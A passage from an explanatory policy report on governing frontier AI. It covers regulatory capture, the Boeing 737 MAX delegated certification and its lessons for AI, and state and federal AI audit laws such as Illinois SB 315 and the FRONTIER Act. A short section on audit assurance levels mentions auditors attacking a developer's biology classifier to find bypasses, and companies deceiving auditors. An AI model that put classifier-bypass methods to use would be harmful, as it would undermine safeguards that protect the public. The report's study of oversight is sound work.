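Dickinson would prefer fewer new rules. He thinks lawmakers who don't understand a new technology will turn to the companies for guidance, and that judges can deal with most harms under the existing law of negligence, fraud and contract. His approach avoids the trade Stigler described, but somebody still has to enforce the existing law. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had allowed advertisers to target housing advertisements by race, and that technology companies had sometimes broken old rules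 for ten years because enforcement officials didn't understand what was happening. Enforcing general laws also takes technical experts who can tell when a company breaks them.

### Remedies

The evidence is strongest for employing expert public staff, because AISI and CAISI have already corrected companies' beliefs about their own products. But it matters who pays these staff. Technology companies have helped to fund technical staff in Congress, and the former congressional staffer said that such expertise makes the "most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. This might be because the staff spot unworkable ideas, or because they share the industry's outlook. Public funding would remove one reason to suspect the latter.

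Funding public-interest groups to take part would probably bring in useful evidence. Civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length, so the groups that already take part don't seem to lack evidence, though they may lack money and early access. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage may come before anyone drafts a law, when companies can influence how officials see the problem. A grant to comment on a finished draft would come too late to influence that stage. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues tested whether such funding changes the rules.

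Disclosure alone seems to do little to prevent capture. Most of the experts who discussed it doubted it would be enough, and one described dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible. Another thought America's laws on lobbying and foreign agents worked well because officials enforced them strictly. But disclosure makes capture easier to detect. Tran and colleagues could do their study because American agencies publish the comments they receive. Nobody can do a similar study of the European standards committee while its minutes and its members' employers are secret.

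Limits on moving between government and industry involve a harder trade-off. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees saw no major problem yet, while others expected one once AI laws take effect, because companies will want to hire the people who wrote them. But AISI became competent quickly partly by recruiting from companies such as DeepMind, and a strict ban on moving in either direction would discourage future recruits. Governments could instead let officials take industry jobs but bar them from lobbying their former colleagues for several years. Ethics offices would need to understand AI companies well enough to enforce this, and one interviewee said they often don't.

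## The Boeing 737 MAX and safety approval delegated to the manufacturer

A regulator that is short of experts can also rely on the company's experts. For more than 50 years the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether American aircraft are safe to fly, has let manufacturers' employees approve parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. It accepted roughly the argument Schmidt later made about AI, that the people who build a complicated product understand it best. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, and investigators examined the approval process in great detail.

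### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. American law lets the FAA delegate many of these findings to qualified people outside the agency. Since 2009 it has mostly done this by authorising a whole unit within a company. Boeing employs the members of its unit, known during the MAX project as authorised representatives, but they act for the FAA when they decide whether a system complies. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate, supervises the unit and issues the certificate that approves the design. It is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself.

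The FAA delegated for practical reasons. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they covered five families of aircraft. If they had checked everything themselves, new aircraft would presumably have waited years for approval. Regulators in most other countries also delegate.

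The safety record seemed to support delegation. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. Better pilot training and air traffic control may also explain that record, so it could not show on its own that delegation was safe. But a regulator that wanted to take back approval work would have struggled to justify the change.

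The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

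### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967, with larger engines in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep it handling like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed.

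Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing staff decided, with an authorised representative's agreement, to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", according to the minutes.

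By then Boeing already had a worrying test result. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance led manufacturers to assume that a pilot would respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought manageable. A pilot who took more than 10 seconds would have had to undo more than twice as much movement.

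The four-second figure came from the FAA, not Boeing. The international panel found no study that supported it, and traced its main component, a three-second reaction time, to at least 1968. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected something to go wrong.

In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which its nose met the oncoming air. MCAS was vulnerable because it used only one of them at a time, and Boeing kept that design.

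In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to move the stabiliser at those speeds, because the aircraft behaved unacceptably when close to a stall. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

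That June, after a test flight, an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, but colleagues discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot might fight the system and leave the aircraft badly out of balance.

By mid-2016, before the MAX entered service, people at Boeing had raised the slow reactions, the single sensor and the repeated activation. The company had the expertise, but it didn't bring together what its people knew. Even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told investigators he hadn't known about any of the three.

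### What reached the FAA

The FAA knew about MCAS, but separate groups within the agency received different pieces of the information. Boeing described the system across several documents, many of them revised from the previous 737, and didn't update some of them when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The detailed safety analysis stayed in Boeing's internal papers, and the summary reached the FAA too late for the agency to influence the design. The FAA had at first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but later delegated the review to Boeing's unit.

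Boeing's risk calculation could also have misled a busy reviewer. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant the chance of it could be no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance that the system would fail by an assumed 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The system could then fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still meet the limit (1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million). According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and using it this way was not standard practice.

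The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser. Boeing therefore had some reason to believe that pilots could cope, but it should not have relied on that belief. After the crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual and let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had barred it from flying.

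### Where the two investigations differ

Both investigations found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and that Boeing's representatives worked under pressure. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". The international panel noted that internal procedures discouraged the representatives from taking concerns directly to FAA engineers.

The investigators disagree about whether the FAA delegated too much. The House report calls the delegation excessive. The panel wrote that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA stays properly involved, and recommended more experienced staff and better communication. But the panel also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, so the two views differ less in practice.

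They differ more on motive. The panel, which the FAA had set up and which included FAA staff, asked whether "inadequate communications" were partly to blame. The House staff, who had 18 months and about 600,000 pages of records, described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and regulatory capture at the FAA. Poor communication does not easily explain the 2013 minutes. The simulator result is less clear. At least four authorised representatives knew of it and the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, but no rule required them to report it. Boeing may have hidden it, or each person who knew may have thought that reporting it was somebody else's job.

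The charge that Boeing captured the FAA fits some of the evidence better than the rest. FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over lightning protection on the 787, which looks like deference to the company. With MCAS, the officials mostly knew too little about the system for deference to explain their decisions. Hiring better engineers would help with that lack of knowledge, but managers could still overrule them.

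### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's flight controls without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour on which the feature relies. The FAA also approves the representatives a company chooses for this work. They can contact FAA staff directly, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work.

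Boeing also had to repair the aircraft. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues in its review of the redesign. It brought in a board of independent experts to evaluate the new software. The MAX returned to service in November 2020.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. This was a manufacturing failure, whereas MCAS was a design failure. One certificate approves a design, and another, the airworthiness certificate, confirms that a finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. The FAA delegates these two kinds of approval separately.

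The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, so FAA inspectors were signing them when the aircraft with the missing bolts left the factory. A public inspector's signature at the end of production evidently didn't guarantee that anyone had checked the work behind the panels. The FAA had tried to return the authority to Boeing in August 2023. The travel blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, from View from the Wing, says the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the attempt wasn't based on objective criteria.

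The next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks so the agency could compare the results. The FAA found similar production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing for all aircraft of both types (FAA, 2026). This comparison is better evidence than a good safety record, but both sets of inspectors could have missed the same defects, and Boeing knew the FAA was comparing. The FAA still inspects and audits the factories, and the decision doesn't let Boeing approve new designs on its own.

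### How far the comparison with AI goes

The pace of AI releases makes the case for delegation look stronger in AI than in aviation. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and waited almost five years for approval, while AI developers may release several models in one year. A regulator that had trouble following one aircraft over that time would find it much harder to keep up with those models.

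But a delegate needs a standard to apply. In aviation, the public regulator sets the required level of safety, and the company's employees judge whether a design meets it. Frontier AI has no comparable standard, so a developer's employee acting for a regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as whether the model stays within that limit. Developers already make both decisions under their own safety frameworks, though they don't claim to act for the public. Aviation-style delegation would give those decisions a government's endorsement while leaving developers to set the standard themselves.

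Aviation also has accident data. The international panel could cite an average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent, because none has happened, and that is weak evidence that the next model will be safe. Even good data can mislead when the product changes, and the 737's long record came from aircraft without MCAS.

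Another difference is that aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, as they did worldwide with the MAX. This power let the FAA prevent further harm from mistakes it discovered late, although it grounded the MAX only after a second crash. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, but AISI can't stop a release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A regulator that can't withdraw a model has more reason to examine it closely before release.

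Some of what went wrong doesn't depend on these features of aviation. Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of the system, and an AI developer can change a model, its tools or its classifiers after an outside test. The developer should have to report such changes and repeat the affected tests. It shouldn't be the only judge of which changes matter, because it may have a financial stake in the decision. Boeing made that decision about MCAS when it risked having to give a large discount.

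AI developers also rely on assumptions about people, such as Anthropic's guess about how many answers a would-be attacker needs. Anthropic has at least been open about its uncertainty, which is better than how the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds was handled. But outsiders should test Anthropic's guess, including with people who behave differently from the company's own testers. They should also test regulators' figures, since the FAA's guidance was no better founded than Boeing's use of it.

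The strongest parallel between Boeing and AI companies concerns employees. Boeing's representatives asked good questions about MCAS, but they raised them with colleagues who had a schedule to meet. An AI company's staff may also be the first to notice a danger, and the dismissals at OpenAI show how unclear the rules on talking to outsiders can be. A protected way to report concerns to a public body would help, as long as that body's staff can understand technical warnings and have the authority to act on them. Requiring companies to disclose unfavourable test results would also help, because employees would not have to risk their careers to report a result like the 10-second response time.

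## Laws that place private auditors under public supervision

Boeing's representatives worked for the company whose designs they approved. A government with too few technical staff can instead have a separate firm do the checking, and supervise that firm. The firm usually conducts an audit, in which a qualified outsider systematically checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on private audits of AI, and two members of Congress introduced a more ambitious federal bill.

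### From regulatory markets to audits

Jack Clark of Anthropic and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, developed the idea of regulatory markets in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* and returned to it in April 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes how the government would set objectives and licensed private regulators would compete over how to achieve them. For example, a legislature might decide that a chatbot must not give a novice significant help with a pathogen. One private regulator could then require classifiers, while another could test each new model by attacking it before release and let the developer choose the safeguards.

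Officials need less technical knowledge to supervise a private regulator than to write the tests themselves. But they still have to notice when the regulator's clients fall short, or its licence means little.

Dean Ball's version, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is voluntary. A private body authorised by the government certifies that a developer has met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer is protected from tort claims, which are civil suits for harm, over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the criminal but generally not the developer. Civil rights and consumer protection claims would be unaffected.

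Because developers could stay under ordinary law, the private bodies would have to offer terms worth accepting. But a careless company that doesn't expect lawsuits has little reason to join. The scheme also takes a legal claim away from victims, which is fair only if certified models are safer.

Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include Ball, propose audits without that exchange. They want private auditors to check developers' claims and judge their practices against the companies' own policies, regulations and the best practice in the industry. They give several reasons for not leaving this to someone else:

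- Companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries.
- Governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all of it.
- Publishing more information isn't enough, because many important details are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

AISI's record weakens the second reason a little, since the British government managed to hire capable testers. But an auditor under this proposal would also examine a company's computer security, decision-making and internal use of models, and would have to keep doing so as these change. Few public bodies could do all that for every leading developer.

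### What an auditor can rule out

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

1. **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
2. **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company.
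3. **AAL-3** would take still less for granted, but the technology and organisation for it don't exist yet.
4. **AAL-4**, also not yet possible, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer says that its biology classifier screens every conversation. At the first level, an auditor could attack the classifier and rule out some easy ways to bypass it, but might have to accept the company's word that customers get the version it tested. At the second, the auditor could also review internal records and question engineers, which would rule out many honest mistakes and some false claims. A company determined to deceive could still falsify the records, and the auditor could confidently rule that out only at the fourth level.

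Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For now, even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty, and a legislature can't change that by requiring a higher level. But the legislature can punish companies for lying to auditors, which may be the best available substitute.

They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when important assumptions behind them stop being true. Otherwise, a yearly report on a product that changes every week could be out of date soon after publication, as the FAA's understanding of MCAS was after Boeing redesigned it.

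### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, enacted that December, rely mainly on disclosure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, developers' main duties in both states are to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Neither state sends anyone into the companies to check whether these disclosures are true.

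Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says gives developers time to prepare.

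Illinois's emergency management agency will receive regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models. Developers must report serious incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

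The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. It can reveal that a company broke a promise to test a model before using it internally, which is very useful because outsiders have struggled to check such promises. But a developer could comply perfectly with an undemanding framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of a year's sales, so the embarrassment of a bad audit will probably matter more than the fine.

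### California's auditors without a duty to audit

California took the opposite approach and began with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about them on 9 September 2026.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by the start of 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show technical competence and independence, and explain the methods they would use. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one of these organisations to develop or operate an AI system. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

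The companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, due by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits that the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can write a favorable report and apply for a job with the client days later.

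The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the registry would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), although the enacted law charges auditors registration fees.

SB 813 began much closer to Ball's proposal. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. In an early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The final law provides only that an audit carried out to one of its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

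Legislators were probably right to drop the presumption. Nobody yet knows how well a certificate predicts safety, and a victim would have had to challenge it with far less access to the evidence than the auditor. But the change also removed companies' main reason to volunteer for certification. California will have a way to recognise good auditors by 2028, but so far developers have little legal reason to use them.

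That may change soon. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws lay the groundwork for future audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that provides for both an audit of compliance and a judgement on whether a company's safeguards are good enough. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September.

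The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires "large" developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that they have. A developer is "large" if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. "Very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion, must also retain a private verifier licensed by a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce.

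The verifier's work would go roughly like this:

1. It applies for a licence, showing that it is independent of the AI industry and setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date.
2. The developer gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that the company uses only internally.
3. At least every six months, it sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the company can't soften the text before the government sees it.
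4. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. If officials think a redaction goes too far, the under secretary reviews it.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development or use, first for up to 45 days and then, after a written finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could challenge an order in court, and no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit on other officials might have restrained the White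 House in June 2026, depending on the legal basis of its order to Anthropic.

An opinion column in Accounting Today objects that the whole bill responds to problems only after somebody discovers them. This seems too harsh, because the six-monthly reports are due even if there has been no incident. But the bill is weaker between a routine report and an emergency, because it requires a company to answer its verifier's recommendations but doesn't clearly require the company to follow them. Later regulations would set when correction is compulsory. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, also wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps early.

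| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must have one** | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody, under these laws | Large developers | Very large developers |
| **Who approves the auditor** | Unclear | A state agency designates or registers it | Nobody, though it must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer | Department of Commerce |
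| **Who pays** | The developer retains the auditor | The audited company may pay | The developer may pay | The developer retains the verifier; regulations would cover funding |
| **What the auditor judges** | Compliance | Controls needed to comply with state law; risks of AI systems | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Whether its safeguards are adequate |
| **Who reads the report** | The law requires some publication | The audited company | The public and officials, with redactions | The public, with redactions; federal officials in full |
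| **What the company gains legally** | Freedom from local AI rules | Evidence that a court may consider | Freedom from similar state duties | Freedom from similar state duties |
| **Sources** | Davis Wright Tremaine, Latham & Watkins, LegiScan | GovBuddy, CalMatters | U.S. House of Representatives, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan | U.S. House of Representatives, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |

Unlike Ball's proposal, which would shield developers from liability, the FRONTIER Act would shield only verifiers. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could sue the verifier that assessed it only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules would be protected from these suits too.

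There is a case for giving verifiers some protection from lawsuits, since the bill counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic and few of them could survive one such claim. But the fear of being sued helps keep auditors careful. A cap on damages would have kept some of that fear without making the work uninsurable.

### What happened when plants stopped paying their auditors

In all these schemes, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays it, or does both. The best evidence on whether that matters comes from factories in India.

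The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a different system. In that half:

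- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- other technicians visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

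The trial tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much the central fund, the repeat visits and the bonuses each contributed to the improvement. It does show that the auditors already had the expertise to measure pollution accurately, but the old system gave them a reason not to.

California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules on compliance audits both forbid companies from making an auditor's payment depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious kind of pressure, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to go easy on the company. Neither text assigns auditors to companies or requires that they be paid from a common fund.

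The federal bill lets the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is similar to Gujarat's repeat visits. If officials ordered these assessments at random as well as when they were suspicious, and assigned them to a different verifier, verifiers would have to expect that someone might check their work. The bill already lets the under secretary charge large developers a fee to fund a register, so a levy to pay verifiers would not be an entirely new kind of charge.

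### Enron and the board that audits auditors

The United States took a different approach to financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services, so disputing the accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

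The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their auditors but barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. It also required a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, to choose the auditors. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects samples of it and can punish the firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, supervises the board.

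Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. They also ask for cooling-off periods, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

The PCAOB is a reasonable model, but its inspectors still regularly find serious faults in audits, so it doesn't prove that inspection eliminates the conflict of interest. Financial auditors also apply detailed accounting rules to past transactions, while AI auditors have fewer rules and must assess harms that haven't happened yet.

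### Can a verifier apply the standard?

Checking compliance is the easier job. If a framework requires a monitor to run during training, an auditor can find out whether it ran, and a second auditor can check the first one's finding. The method used in Gujarat depended on questions that could be rechecked in this way, in that case by measuring a chimney's emissions again.

Adequacy is much harder to judge. The FRONTIER Act directs verifiers to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $20 billion and the damage from the worst plausible accident at $10 trillion. On a simple calculation, the benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of the accident is below 0.2%, or 1 in 500 ($20 billion ÷ $10 trillion). The verifier would then have to say whether the true chance is closer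 to 1 in 300 or 1 in 1,000, and I don't think any existing test could show which.

A decision about acceptable risk is also hidden in the numbers. This standard allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more profitable or useful, even if its benefits go mostly to customers and the danger falls on everyone. Fathom praises the bill for setting "one public standard", but although Congress would have chosen the words, a private firm would do most of the weighing of benefits against danger. The under secretary approves each verifier's methods and sets minimum requirements for assessments, and could use those powers to publish firmer limits, such as how much help a model may give with a known pathogen. Verifiers could then measure models against a limit that a public official had to defend.

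Supporters reply that writing today's tests into law would be worse. That is a reasonable argument, given how often Anthropic has had to revise its own thresholds. Under the bill, verifiers can change their methods as the science improves, and lose their licences if those methods become obsolete. This handles the technical uncertainty fairly well, though better tests can't determine how much risk to accept.

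### Too few auditors, or too many lenient ones

The shortage of specialists that limits embedded evaluators will limit auditors too. The FRONTIER Act seems designed with this in mind, because its verification duty does not begin until a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier with capacity to take a client. If no good applicant came forward, the duty would never start. Illinois sets a fixed date instead, which pushes the market to produce auditors but may also fill it with firms skilled at paperwork that know little about models.

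Licensed verifiers may subcontract specialised parts of an assessment but remain responsible for the whole, so a small firm could bring in biologists when it needed them. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is also a fellow, expects the market to attract engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government institutes. AISI and METR could lose staff as a result.

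More auditors would make it easier for a developer to choose a lenient one. Competition improves a service when customers want it to be good, but a developer might prefer a verifier that is quick, cheap and easily satisfied. Under the bill, the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But the threat depends on the government's ability to discover bad approvals, and catastrophes are too rare to expose them in time. The under secretary would need technical staff to find them, perhaps from CAISI, so private auditing would reduce the government's need for expertise but not eliminate it.

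Assigning verifiers at random would deal more directly with companies shopping for verifiers. This might be awkward while there are only a few verifiers and some know one company's systems much better than another's, so officials could start by randomly assigning only the extra assessments.

### Companies that support the audits

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and Clark helped invent regulatory markets while working in the industry. A skeptic may conclude that the companies have chosen the mildest supervision available.

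They might have, but the Illinois law also requires an outside audit, which California and New York don't, and an auditor with access to internal records could embarrass OpenAI. By the test applied to Anthropic's lobbying, a company deserves some credit for supporting a costly and enforceable new duty. It would deserve more if the auditor could find a framework too weak, not just check that the company followed it.

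The federal bill would give developers a larger benefit by stopping states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors say this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. One national system could well be better than three overlapping ones, especially with so few auditors. But Congress could keep the clause and weaken the bill's verification rules before passing it. Developers would then be free of the audits in Illinois, and the public would get very little in return.
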